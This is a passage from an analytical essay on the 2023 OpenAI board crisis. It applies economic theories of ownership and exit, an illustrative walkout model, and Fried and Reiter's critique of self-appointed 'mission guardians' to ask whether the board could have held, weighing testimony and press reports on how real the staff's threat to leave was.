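Tallarita does not claim that every board must fail. Board Agenda (2023) quotes him as saying that "perhaps it is possible to design a waterproof solution", though no corporate planner has yet come up with one. He thinks AI companies should make board composition a top priority, and he wants directors who see the risks differently from the developers. But he considers these measures a stopgap and concludes that only governments can control the catastrophic risks.

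Toner and McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Altman, reached a similar conclusion. They wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that, after serving on OpenAI's board, they had come to think "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" (quoted in the newsletter Transformer). They called for outside regulation of AI companies (Business Insider, *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted to govern*, 2024).

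Toner and McCauley faced the pressure themselves, so their judgement deserves some weight. They also have an interest in the conclusion, because if no board could have held, their preparation can't be blamed for the result. Their claim is also weaker than the claim that employees' power to leave defeats any board. A board that can't "reliably" withstand pressure may still withstand it sometimes, and "profit incentives" covers those of investors and executives as well as those of employees who might leave.

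### What an owner can control

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Managers take complaints more seriously from people who could leave, although people who can leave easily may not bother to complain. Loyalty makes people try voice for longer before they go. The letter from OpenAI's staff was a complaint backed by a threat of exit, and many who signed it presumably wanted to stay.

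An owner keeps the company's assets when employees leave, but how much their leaving matters to the owner depends on how much they need those assets. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) treats ownership as the right to keep other people away from an asset. The owner of a machine, for example, decides who may work on it. This gives the owner some control over people who need the machine to earn a living, because they have a reason to please whoever can lock them out.

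Their example is a chef on a luxury yacht. The chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine and then provide a service worth 240 to a tycoon, the only possible customer. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later share the 240 with the skipper and the tycoon. He expects 80, which is less than the training costs, so he doesn't train. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper is replaceable and drops out of the bargaining. The chef then expects half of 240, or 120, so he trains. Ownership of the yacht therefore determines whether the chef acts in the tycoon's interest.

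The example depends on Hart and Moore's condition that there are no other yachts nearby. If another yacht would take the chef on the same terms, the owner could no longer influence him by threatening to put him ashore. Microsoft's offer gave OpenAI's researchers that kind of alternative. OpenAI's directors could lock people out of the company's code and models, but Microsoft supplied and controlled the computing power, which was the physical asset the researchers could least do without.

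Oliver Hart makes the point about staff more directly in his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017). He imagines a power plant that depends on the coal mine next door. If the plant's owner buys the mine, the owner can order its manager to dig cleaner coal and dismiss her if she refuses. But if nobody else can run the mine, buying it "would not be worth much", because the manager can demand a huge pay rise before she obeys. Ownership helps only because managers are usually "somewhat replaceable". People can't be bought or sold along with a firm, a premise Moore also used in *The Firm as a Collection of Assets* (1991).

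This theory suggests that indispensable people should own the assets they work with, which is nearly the opposite of OpenAI's arrangement. But Hart and Moore asked how to encourage investments that increase the total gain, whereas OpenAI's founders wanted a board that could refuse some of the gain if the mission required it. We can use the theory to predict that such a board will be weak, but not to show that it is a mistake.

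Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales studied firms that have few physical assets to withhold. Their paper *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms* (2001) describes how institutional investors tried to discipline the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi by cutting the pay of its chairman, Maurice Saatchi. He left and took many key executives and some important clients with him. His power came partly from his own talent and partly from colleagues who had grown used to working with him and would have been much less productive without him. Altman may have had the same kind of hold over OpenAI's staff, which would explain why so many of them objected to his removal.

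Rajan and Zingales add that plentiful outside finance made such departures easier, because employees who could raise money elsewhere no longer depended on their employer for it. They cite Amar Bhide's finding that 71% of the companies on the Inc 500, a list of young, fast-growing American firms, had founders who took up an opportunity created by their previous employer.

But they don't conclude that owners are helpless. They think Saatchi's directors should have taken part much earlier in decisions about who reported to whom and who dealt with which clients, so that fewer relationships depended on one man. Their separate paper, *Power in a Theory of the Firm*, argues that controlling access to critical resources can be a better source of power than ownership. At OpenAI this would have meant directors who knew the leading researchers and had a say in who ran the main projects. Such a board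 would have been much more intrusive than the one the governance specialists recommended, and Altman would probably have resisted it.

### When everyone waits to see who leaves

A small model shows how these forces could combine. Its numbers are invented, and the result depends only on which are larger.

Suppose an OpenAI job with Altman in charge and the share sale going ahead is worth 100 to each employee. After the dismissal, staying is worth 90 if everyone else stays but 20 if everyone else leaves, because departures make the work harder and reduce the value of the shares. If *n* is the proportion of colleagues who leave, staying is worth 90 − 70*n*. Leaving without a job to go to is worth 55.

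An employee will leave if 55 is more than 90 − 70*n*, which is true when more than half of the others leave. Staying is worth 90 if all the others stay but only 20 if they all leave, so everyone staying and everyone leaving are both stable outcomes, and which one happens depends on what employees expect each other to do. A bank run works the same way, since depositors who would otherwise keep their money in the bank rush to withdraw it once they think others will.

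Without an outside offer, the same staff with the same opinion of the board might either stay or walk out. Walking out would leave each of them with 55 instead of 90, so they have a reason to hesitate. A threat to resign together is credible only if each person believes most of the others mean it.

Now suppose another company guarantees every employee a matching job, with the same pay and colleagues, worth 95. An employee who takes it gets 95 whatever the others do, so she no longer risks losing out by leaving alone. Staying is worth 90 at best, so "all stay" is no longer stable and everyone leaves unless the board gives in. The threat is now credible even if the employees don't trust one another. They would still prefer to have Altman back, which is worth 100, so we would expect them to sign a letter demanding his return before anyone leaves.

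The offer has this effect only if it is good enough. If the new job is worth only 83, perhaps because employees doubt that the offer will be honoured in full, both outcomes are possible again. But it now takes only a little over 10% of the staff to start a general exit, instead of more than half.

A public letter can also matter without any offer, because it shows each employee what the others intend. An employee who sees that 90% of her colleagues have signed may conclude that staying will soon be worth very little. But signing is much easier than resigning, so she also has to guess how many are bluffing.

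Employees have different prospects, which makes a company more fragile than the simple version suggests. Suppose 20% of the staff could get 95 elsewhere, 35% could get 78, and the remaining 45% only 55. The first group leaves at once. Staying is now worth 76 to everyone else, so the second group leaves too, although its members would have stayed if the first group had. With 55% of the staff gone, staying is worth 51.5, and the last group follows. Four-fifths of these employees would have preferred that everyone stay. A board in this position needs to keep the first fifth, who at an AI company are likely to be its best-known researchers. Rajan and Zingales similarly recommend a loyal core of employees who would lose by moving and whose presence discourages others from leaving to compete.

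### What the directors had to compare

The directors were choosing on behalf of a mission, so each outcome should be valued by how well it serves that mission. Suppose that keeping the dismissal in force is worth 100 if the staff stay and 10 if they scatter to different employers, while reinstating Altman is worth 50. If the chance that the staff leave is *p*, refusing to reinstate him is worth 100 − 90*p* on average. This is more than 50 when *p* is below about 56%, so the board should refuse as long as it thinks the chance of a walkout is lower than that.

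Microsoft's offer makes a walkout both more likely and worse for the mission. If the researchers move to Microsoft together, they can build the same systems for a company whose directors have no duty to OpenAI's mission. If that outcome is worth −20 instead of 10 in this calculation, the board should give in once the chance of a walkout passes about 42%. A director who had no doubts about dismissing Altman could still reasonably vote to take him back.

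Directors can also disagree about how much each outcome is worth. According to Sutskever, Toner told executives that the destruction of OpenAI would be consistent with the mission. A director who values an emptied company at 60 and Altman's return at 50 should refuse to reinstate him however many employees threaten to leave, even though the board would lose the company. The theory doesn't show that she would be wrong, because it takes the directors' view of the mission as given.

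A reputation for never giving in would help a board only if "all stay" is still a stable outcome. Employees who know that the board won't give in gain nothing from threatening it, and those without a good offer may go back to work. But employees with a better job waiting will take it. Murati told Altman that the directors did not care if everyone quit, and she still signed the letter.

Negotiating well can make a board more likely to give in. D'Angelo kept his seat, and the directors secured an inquiry into Altman's conduct. Each concession they won made giving in better for the mission, so they had less reason to risk a walkout.

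### Which reforms change the numbers

If this picture is roughly right, we can judge any reform by whether it makes staying more attractive, makes leaving less attractive, or improves what would remain of the company if others left. The table uses the same invented numbers. Its last column gives the share of colleagues who would have to leave before an employee preferred to follow them.

| Situation | Staying, if all others stay | Leaving | Tipping point |
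|---|---|---|---|
| No outside offer | 90 | 55 | 50% |
| No offer, and staff accept the board's reasons | 97 | 55 | 60% |
| No offer, and the share sale has closed | 95 | 62 | 47% |
| The partner can't hire staff, but rivals can | 90 | 75 | 21% |
| Guaranteed matching job | 90 | 95 | None: everyone leaves |
| Matching job, but staff accept the board's reasons | 97 | 95 | 3% |

If employees had believed that Altman had misled the directors in ways that mattered, they might have been more willing to stay and work for someone else. In the table, this is enough to make "all stay" possible again even when a matching job is available, but it would take only about 3% of the staff, or roughly 23 people at OpenAI, to undo it. The board would therefore have had to either persuade nearly everyone or do its persuading before Microsoft made its offer. A successor whom the staff respected would have a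 similar effect.

Waiting until the share sale closed might not have made a revolt less likely. Employees would have had less to lose from the dismissal, but those who had sold their shares would also have given up less by leaving. Rajan and Zingales describe shares that employees earn gradually as a kind of glue, because people have to stay to collect them, and a sale weakens it by turning some of the shares into cash. Waiting slightly lowers the tipping point with the numbers in the table, but would raise it with some others.

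The contract with Microsoft could have mattered most. Before taking the investment, OpenAI could have asked Microsoft to promise not to hire its staff as a group. If Microsoft had agreed, and if courts would enforce such a promise, the staff would not have had the offer of matching jobs there. The contract could also have guaranteed OpenAI's supply of computing power after a change of chief executive. But other companies wanted the same researchers, so leaving would still have been worth more than 55 to many of them. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's money when it negotiated, so it was poorly placed to ask for protection against Microsoft.

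Adding seats to the board would not by itself have made employees more willing to stay. An employee comparing two jobs has no direct reason to care whether four people or seven voted to dismiss Altman. A larger board could matter indirectly, if the staff trusted its members and their agreement made the reasons for the dismissal more believable.

### Problems with the theory

The title of this section overstates what the economics supports. Employees' power to leave defeats every board only if they can get something better elsewhere than the best they could hope for by staying. Otherwise, everyone staying is a possible outcome, and a board may survive if it can persuade employees to expect it. The dispute over OpenAI therefore depends partly on how good Microsoft's offer really was and how many people would have taken it.

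The theory is also too easy to apply after the event. The board gave in, so we infer that the staff had good outside options. If the staff had gone back to work on the Tuesday, we could have inferred that their options were poor, or that they had settled on the other stable outcome. To test the theory properly, someone would have to measure employees' outside options before a revolt and then predict the result. None of these writers did that for OpenAI.

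The Saatchi case shows that investors can lose a sizeable part of a firm by asserting their rights, but it doesn't show that they can be forced to reverse their decision, as OpenAI's board was. A mission-driven board might accept a loss on that scale and still have a working organisation.

The theory's other serious weakness is that it treats what employees want as fixed. Nothing in the model explains why the value of staying is 90 and not 97. Yet the staff had agreed to work under terms that put the mission ahead of their financial stake, and they accused the directors in their letter of damaging that mission. Some may have been protecting their shares, some may have admired Altman, and others may have thought the board had behaved badly but would have changed their minds if it had given them evidence. Employees with any of these motives would have signed the letter, but not all of them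 would have responded the same way if the board had explained itself.

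## The case that the board should not have been able to hold

Another objection is that OpenAI should never have given its directors so much power. They controlled billions of dollars of other people's money, and no investor or employee could replace them. On this view, the staff revolt could be seen as a crude correction of a mistake that an ordinary company's directors probably wouldn't have made.

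Fried and Reiter (2026), two scholars at Harvard Law School, make the fullest version of this case in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*. They write mainly for investors, but their argument also bears on whether the board served its own mission.

### Directors without a boss

Fried and Reiter study "mission guardians", their term for directors or trustees who choose their own successors and may put a mission above investors' profit. A company that gives guardians power over investors relies on three beliefs: that it should be run partly for society's benefit, that directors appointed by investors won't run it that way, and that a few people who answer only to themselves will. Fried and Reiter are sceptical of the third belief. They call guardians "agents without principals", since an agent normally acts for somebody who can replace her.

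Guardians also lack a financial reason to do the job well. A company can tie an ordinary director's pay to the share price, so that she gains when the owners do. It can't tie her pay to a goal as open-ended as benefiting humanity, because nobody can say how much of it she has achieved. OpenAI's three outside directors held no equity in the company, which spared them a financial temptation but also meant they would lose no money if they misjudged the mission.

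Critics usually expect guardians to do too little, because guardians need investors' money and must keep employees who are paid partly in shares. The Harvard Law Review's argument about superstakeholders is one example. Fried and Reiter add that guardians may do too much. Because nobody can hold guardians to account, they may hurt investors and set back the mission at the same time, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". They don't count hurting investors to advance the mission as a failure, because the arrangement exists to allow it.

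### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

Their main precedent is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company that the consumer goods group Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to give it a board of eleven, nine of whom would choose one another and their successors. Unilever controlled finances and operations and appointed the chief executive, while the board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. For two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. The directors say that in 2008 they even persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Vermont.

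In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence of the businessman who made and sold its ice cream in Israel, because its directors objected to sales in territory beyond Israel's 1967 borders. At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever securities. Unilever's market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion, although it had also published disappointing results at about that time. In June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit by giving the licensee what he needed to keep selling the ice cream indefinitely, both in Israel and in the territory where the directors had tried to end sales.

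They sued Unilever in 2022 and again in 2024. Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in December 2025, and the new parent company introduced term limits that forced out the chair and two other directors. The remaining self-appointed directors resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

The history is a little less one-sided than "double trouble" suggests. To settle the directors' first lawsuit, Unilever promised to buy almonds from a Palestinian collective and give $5 million to humanitarian and human rights groups, though it later refused to approve the groups the chair selected. Fried and Reiter also concede that the directors may have cared more about taking a stand than succeeding. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper,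 which is a reason to read their account with some care.

The Ben & Jerry's case is a limited guide to OpenAI. Unilever defeated the Ben & Jerry's directors because, as owner, it controlled the money and the chief executive. Nobody had such powers over OpenAI's directors, who lost because employees could leave. The case is therefore some evidence that insulated directors may overreach, but little evidence about whether a revolt by employees will stop them.

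### Did OpenAI's directors defeat their own aim?

OpenAI's directors endangered the investors' entire stake, and when the crisis ended, Altman was back in charge and most of the directors had gone. Murati and Sutskever, whom press reports described as among the more safety-minded people at OpenAI, later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter conclude that OpenAI may well have become less safe.

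The board did put investors' money at risk, but OpenAI had given them an unusually clear warning that it would be wise to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation". The risk is a good reason for future investors to avoid such companies or demand a lower price, but a weaker complaint on behalf of people who had read the warning and invested anyway.

The claim about safety is harder to establish. Murati had wanted Altman to remain chief executive, so his return probably wasn't the main reason she later left. Sutskever testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company, though he might have said that out of tact. We also don't know what OpenAI would have done if the board had never acted.

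It is also unclear whether the directors were trying to make OpenAI more cautious. After leaving the board, Toner wrote that the decision concerned its ability to supervise the company and that the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI's work, Fortune reported at the time. Fried and Reiter allow that the directors may have had other motives, but say the double trouble followed regardless. Those motives still matter when deciding what to change. If the directors dismissed Altman because they valued safety more than profit, their independence from investors was central to the crisis, but if they couldn't believe what he told them, directors chosen by investors might have wanted him gone too.

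Fried and Reiter have only two examples of guardians whom investors could not remove, and OpenAI's arrangement came with its founders' decision to start as a nonprofit, not from a considered experiment. The paper's comparison with the chocolate maker Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk helps narrow the claim. A self-perpetuating trust controls Hershey and a foundation controls Novo Nordisk, but both owners need the company's profits to pay for their charitable work, so they have little reason to quarrel with investors. The trouble seems to come from combining self-appointed directors with a mission that may require the company to give up profit.

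### What directors chosen by investors would have done

Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened under "normal directors", whom people with money at risk can appoint and replace. This is plausible for OpenAI, because a director who answered to Microsoft or the other investors would have had strong reasons to settle the dispute privately, especially with a share sale under way.

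But this board would have avoided the revolt by keeping Altman in his job, as the full board of nine probably would have done. Directors who depend on investors for their seats will seldom turn down a profitable course for the sake of the mission. They would avoid a clash between profit and mission by giving up the power the nonprofit was meant to provide.

Fried and Reiter acknowledge this cost. They observe that Anthropic's investors can override its trustees with a large enough majority, and that this protects investors by weakening the trustees' ability to pursue the mission. They also say they do not know whether society is better off with a board like OpenAI's. They argue only that guardians carry a risk other writers had missed, not that nobody should have them.

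Their counterfactual leaves out another point in favour of accountable directors. If directors appointed by investors had lost confidence in Altman and dismissed him, Microsoft and the other investors would probably have supported the decision, and Microsoft would have had little reason to offer jobs to the whole staff. Employees would then have lacked the guaranteed alternative described in the previous section's model, making a general walkout less likely. Such a board might dismiss chief executives less often but keep to its decision more often when it did. But it would have this support only for decisions investors liked, and OpenAI's founders had designed the nonprofit to make decisions that investors might not like.

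### The argument that the board chose rightly and lost

Five days after OpenAI announced Altman's return, Ann Skeet, who directs work on leadership ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, defended the board in *OpenAI’s board might have been dysfunctional–but they made the right choice*. Skeet (2023) argues that a nonprofit's directors hold the organisation in trust for the community it serves, which in OpenAI's case is all of humanity, and that they have cause to act if they think the chief executive isn't fulfilling its mission. If so, the directors can't be faulted for putting the mission ahead of investors' money, because that was their job.

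Charity law also weakens the claim that the directors answered to nobody, because state attorneys general can enforce a charity's purposes. But Tallarita, whom Fried and Reiter cite on this point, thinks these officials are too busy and understaffed to do this adequately, so the supervision may have been limited in practice.

Skeet acknowledged that outsiders did not yet know how Altman had failed to be candid, so she was better able to defend the directors' right to act than their judgement of him. Toner gave more evidence in a 2024 interview, where she said that all four directors who dismissed Altman had decided they could not believe what he told them. She called this "a completely unworkable place to be in as a board" (Fortune (2024)). After hearing her, the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board* that the evidence since the crisis had supported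 his view that the board was right to call Altman out.

The 2026 trial added sworn testimony from Murati that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, and that she did not think he was telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Other former directors and executives described him as dishonest and resistant to oversight. Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was unaware of such accusations when Musk's lawyer put them to him (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*).

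This makes it more likely that the directors had good reason to distrust Altman, but it doesn't show that they established the facts before they acted. Sutskever's memo to the outside directors included what appears to be the same incident with the safety board. He testified that he got the account from Murati and had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had allegedly misreported. He didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

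Even if the directors were right about Altman, they could still have been wrong to keep him out once the staff threatened to leave. Skeet noted that directors must also manage a charity's assets prudently, and that OpenAI could neither do research nor release products if most of its staff quit. The duty to the mission therefore doesn't require a board to hold out regardless of the consequences. The directors had to ask whether OpenAI without most of its staff would serve humanity better than OpenAI with Altman back in charge.

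### "Consistent with the mission"

Fried and Reiter quote an exchange from the New York Times in which Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors during the crisis that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One director answered that destroying the company "could be consistent with the board's mission". In Sutskever's account, Toner said that it would be consistent with the mission.

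The "could be" version is hard to dispute, because a charity set up to protect humanity should prefer closing a company to letting it build something catastrophic. The blunter version implies that the directors already faced such a choice in November 2023, which has much less support. Even Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, disagreed.

The wording of the mission also matters. Skeet quotes the version on OpenAI's website, which was "to ensure" that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. OpenAI could in principle do this by closing, or by helping someone else build the technology. Fried and Reiter quote another version, from the creation of the for-profit arm, which was "to build" artificial general intelligence that is safe and benefits everyone. OpenAI could do little to fulfil that version if it lost its researchers.

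### What would have been left

If the directors had kept Altman out and almost all the employees had left, OpenAI would still have had its trained models, its code, its contracts, including those with customers and Microsoft, and a charter that committed it to the mission. The directors would have decided whether to keep selling access to the models, restrict them or withdraw them. By the most widely repeated count, about 25 of the 770 employees had not signed the letter, and some who had signed might have stayed.

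With only a few staff left, OpenAI would still have been a real organisation, but a much weaker one. It needed engineers and Microsoft's computers to run its models. Customers could have moved to competitors if the service became unreliable, and rivals would soon have released better models. OpenAI's contracts would have been worth less if it couldn't fulfil them. The charter would have remained in force, but only for the few people still working there. They might have done useful safety research or advised governments, but a charity could fund that work without first losing an AI company.

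Microsoft could have gained Altman, Brockman and hundreds of people who already knew how to build OpenAI's models together. Fried and Reiter report that it had a 49% stake in OpenAI's operating company, but profits from that stake were capped and outside directors could stop the company's work. Neither limit would have applied to a team of Microsoft's own. Skeet thought Nadella had hedged well by offering the jobs while still planning to work with OpenAI.

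Much of Microsoft's investment would also have been worth far less, and it might have had to rebuild systems that its products relied on. How long rebuilding took would have depended on its rights to OpenAI's existing technology. If Microsoft could use and modify the models freely, the new team could have started almost where it left off. Otherwise, the directors would still have had something valuable to bargain with, and holding firm at the cost of the company would have delayed the work for longer.

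A delay might have been worthwhile if the directors thought the whole field was moving too fast. But Fried and Reiter point out that when one company gives up a profitable project for its mission, companies without guardians will hurry to take it up. By emptying OpenAI, the board would have stopped one organisation while supplying its competitors with experienced researchers. A director would prefer this outcome only if they thought Altman's return was very dangerous, or Microsoft's control much safer than Altman's.

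### The talks with Anthropic

A merger with Anthropic could have made what remained of OpenAI far more valuable to the mission. Even if most of OpenAI's staff had left, Anthropic's researchers, some of whom had worked there, could have used OpenAI's models and code. The directors would then have handed the company to people who might share their aims, instead of overseeing one with few employees left.

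The two companies briefly discussed a merger. Sutskever testified that a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership came up on the Saturday or Sunday after the dismissal. The Information reported that a deal could have put Dario Amodei in charge of OpenAI. The press reported at the time that Amodei had declined to discuss a merger, but Sutskever described a call that included Dario and his sister Daniela Amodei. He recalled that Anthropic's leaders were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, which he could not identify, and the talks ended soon afterwards.

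The participants disagree about who wanted the deal. Sutskever said he was very unhappy about it, but that the other directors were "a lot more supportive" and Toner seemed the most supportive of all. He didn't know whether she had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition* quotes a post in which Toner denied that she was the one who made the call happen and disputed his recollection that other directors supported a merger. Sutskever's account is sworn, but he was recalling a hurried weekend almost two years later, and on both points he was describing other people's actions or views.

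On either account, the talks came before Microsoft's offer and the staff letter on Monday. OpenAI still had nearly all its employees when the directors discussed a merger, so the talks don't show that they had a plan for the company if its staff left. A merger agreed after a walkout would have been harder to carry out, because OpenAI would have had less to offer and Microsoft, which supplied its computers, would have been employing most of its former staff. The merger might also have driven away people who would otherwise have stayed. Sutskever had supported the dismissal, but he "really did not want" to join forces with Anthropic.

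## How real the threat to leave was

The directors would have been left with an empty company only if the staff meant their threat to leave. If most were bluffing, a steadier board could have waited a few days, seen people go back to work and kept Altman out. The directors seem to have considered this. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), which carried Financial Times reporting, cited a person with direct knowledge of the negotiations as saying the board was prepared to test employees' willingness to quit. That was on Monday, and by late Tuesday the board had agreed to take Altman back, so the test never took place.

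### Signing and resigning

Signing the letter didn't commit employees to very much. Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* quotes the signatories as saying they "may choose to resign" and join the new Microsoft subsidiary. A later line, quoted in *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*, was firmer. "We will take this step imminently", they wrote, unless all the directors resigned and the board appointed two new lead independent directors and reinstated Altman and Brockman. But they set no date, so an employee could sign and keep working at OpenAI without breaking a promise.

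The signatories also accepted less than they had demanded. The letter called for every director to resign, but D'Angelo kept his seat, and no signatory is known to have quit over it. Altman's return seems to have been their only firm condition.

The number of signatures rose quickly on the Monday. An early count, which the journalist Kara Swisher posted and Tech Monitor reproduced, was 505 of 700 employees. Vance, Ludlow and Savov, in *OpenAI staff threaten to quit in favor of Microsoft*, reported about 600 of roughly 770. By the end of the day it was 747 of 770, according to the Financial Times report. If the company had 770 employees throughout, the share who had signed rose from about two-thirds to 97% within a day. The Associated Press, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), could not confirm that every signature came from an employee, but no later account suggests that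 many were false.

The early signatures are better evidence of conviction than the late ones. Somebody who signed among the first few hundred was criticising directors who might still be in charge the following week. By Monday evening, not signing had become the greater risk, because if Altman came back, the few people who hadn't asked for him would be easy to identify. *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*, Sohail's summary of interviews by Business Insider, reports that some employees later said they had felt pressure to sign. The 97% figure therefore shows that almost everyone preferred Altman's return to being seen to oppose it, but not how many would have left.

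Far fewer people actually resigned. Brockman and three senior researchers did so on the Friday. SemiAnalysis described two of the researchers, Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, as key leaders on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 models. Dozens more people announced their resignations on Sunday night. There is no reliable full count, and some of those who announced their resignations may not have ended their employment. According to Altman, everyone who had left was back by 29 November.

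Even if "dozens" meant 70 or 80 people, only about a tenth of the staff had gone further than signing the letter when the board gave in. Waiting could still have been risky, because a tenth may have been nearly enough to start a general exit. In the bargaining model described earlier, which uses invented numbers, departures on roughly that scale could start one if employees had some doubts about Microsoft's offer. The people who had already resigned also included the director of research, whose departure would have mattered more than most.

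### What Microsoft had prepared

Court exhibits from *Musk v. Altman* show that by the Saturday, Microsoft had begun setting up a subsidiary to carry out its offer. At 8:25 that evening, about 32 hours after the dismissal, Nadella sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer. GeekWire reported from the filings that Microsoft had finished the legal work for the subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (short for "responsible artificial intelligence"), and could file the papers when Washington state's registry opened on Monday morning. Smith wrote that Microsoft would then fund the subsidiary and support Altman "in whatever way is needed", and Altman replied "kk".

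The American Bazaar, covering Nadella's testimony in May 2026, reported that the legal work took 24 hours, which is a little faster than the messages show. The subsidiary did not yet legally exist on Saturday. But by the time the directors turned Altman down on Sunday night, he had known for a full day that he could probably take his colleagues to Microsoft. Nadella announced the hiring just before midnight in California, when it was already Monday on the East Coast.

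Nadella told the court that he had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any other departing employees because the staff were planning to quit en masse. "I didn't want them to create a separate company", he said, or to let recruiters pick them off (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). He also said he had wanted to help the board "get control of their own employees", but offering all of those employees another job seems unlikely to have done that.

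Toner, who testified the week before him, described the opposite effect. She said Microsoft's involvement had "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" to leave together and had given Altman more leverage. She said the offer had "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission. Her testimony is the most direct evidence of why the directors reversed their decision, and it fits the timing.

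Both witnesses had reasons to present the threat as real. Microsoft was a defendant, accused of helping OpenAI's leaders betray a charity, so it suited Nadella to present the offer as a response to a walkout that was coming anyway. Toner was explaining why she had given up a decision she believed in. But they agree that a mass departure was a serious possibility, which counts against the view that the threat was empty.

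An email that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, sent that weekend supports Nadella on one point. Scott told colleagues that a "whole horde" of OpenAI employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to express loyalty and say they would resign. His account was second-hand, but he wrote it before any trial was in prospect. On Saturday Fortune relayed a New York Times report that Altman and Brockman had spent Friday night planning a new AI company and discussing which former colleagues to include. Some of the staff therefore had somewhere to go before Microsoft publicly offered them anything.

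### The price of hiring everyone

According to GeekWire, Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and unvested shares. That was nearly twice the $13 billion Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, or about $32 million for each of 770 employees. Packages must have varied widely, because this average is many times what the typical employee had.

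Microsoft's estimate of the cost was not a promise to pay it, but it makes it less likely that the offer was only for show. Microsoft could have afforded the sum, spread over several years. But OpenAI's employees did not know about the estimate in November 2023. They had an assurance that Microsoft had positions for all of them, and according to Business Insider's interviews, the promise to match their pay was only verbal. The directors and the staff both had to guess how reliable that assurance was.

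### California's rule on non-compete agreements

OpenAI could not have used its employment contracts to stop employees from joining Microsoft. Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that restrain anyone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions, such as for someone who sells a business. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the California Supreme Court rejected even narrow non-compete clauses for employees. In a state that enforced such clauses, the board might have asked a court to keep its leading researchers out of rival laboratories for a year, and waiting would have been a much stronger strategy.

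The directors had some legal protection. Employees who leave a Californian company may not take its trade secrets, so OpenAI could have sued anyone who copied code or model files before leaving. Such lawsuits would have been useful against a start-up founded by Altman, but less so against Microsoft, which already had a licence to much of the same technology.

### Reasons to think it was partly a bluff

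After Altman's return, several current and former employees told Business Insider that hardly anyone had wanted to work for Microsoft. One called it the slowest of the big technology companies. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* quotes a former employee, still in touch with the staff, who called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Another person said Altman was not the best chief executive but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake".

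These accounts deserve some weight, because people seldom volunteer that they were bluffing. But the speakers were anonymous, few in number and talking after they had won, when they could safely play down a move to Microsoft. Employees who disliked Microsoft could also have been serious about leaving rather than working for the old board, because other companies wanted to hire them. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, had publicly offered to match OpenAI researchers' salaries, and one investor told the Financial Times that rival companies were "crawling all over" the staff.

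Carter (2023), in *OpenAI staff are putting their visas at risk*, reported that several signatories depended on their jobs for the right to stay in the United States. Their signatures are in one way more convincing than other people's, since they had more to lose, but they would also have had more reason to hesitate before resigning. A worker on an H-1B visa, the common type for skilled staff, normally has up to 60 days after leaving a job to find another sponsor. A move to Microsoft, which sponsors many such workers, would have been manageable, but resigning without a written offer, or to join a company that did not exist yet, would have risked their right to stay.

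Microsoft had its own reasons to hope nobody accepted the offer. It used OpenAI's models in its office software and sold access to them through its cloud business, so OpenAI's collapse would have disrupted Microsoft's products. Fortune (2023) pointed out during the crisis that Microsoft might still owe OpenAI billions under existing agreements while also paying to build a replacement. Planning documents from early 2023, disclosed by a court in 2026, set a target return of $92 billion on its investment, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). Hiring hundreds of people on OpenAI's terms would also have angered Microsoft's own employees, who had faced more than 10,000 layoffs and a pay freeze in 2023.

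On the Monday and Tuesday, neither Nadella nor Altman acted as though the move to Microsoft was the main plan. Jones (2023) reported in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing* that on Monday Nadella would not say whether Altman was technically a Microsoft employee and signalled that he was open to Altman's return to OpenAI. On Tuesday Nadella, Scott and Smith exchanged messages with Altman about who should sit on OpenAI's new board. When Altman proposed the final three names, he added, "it's bullshit but i want to save this".

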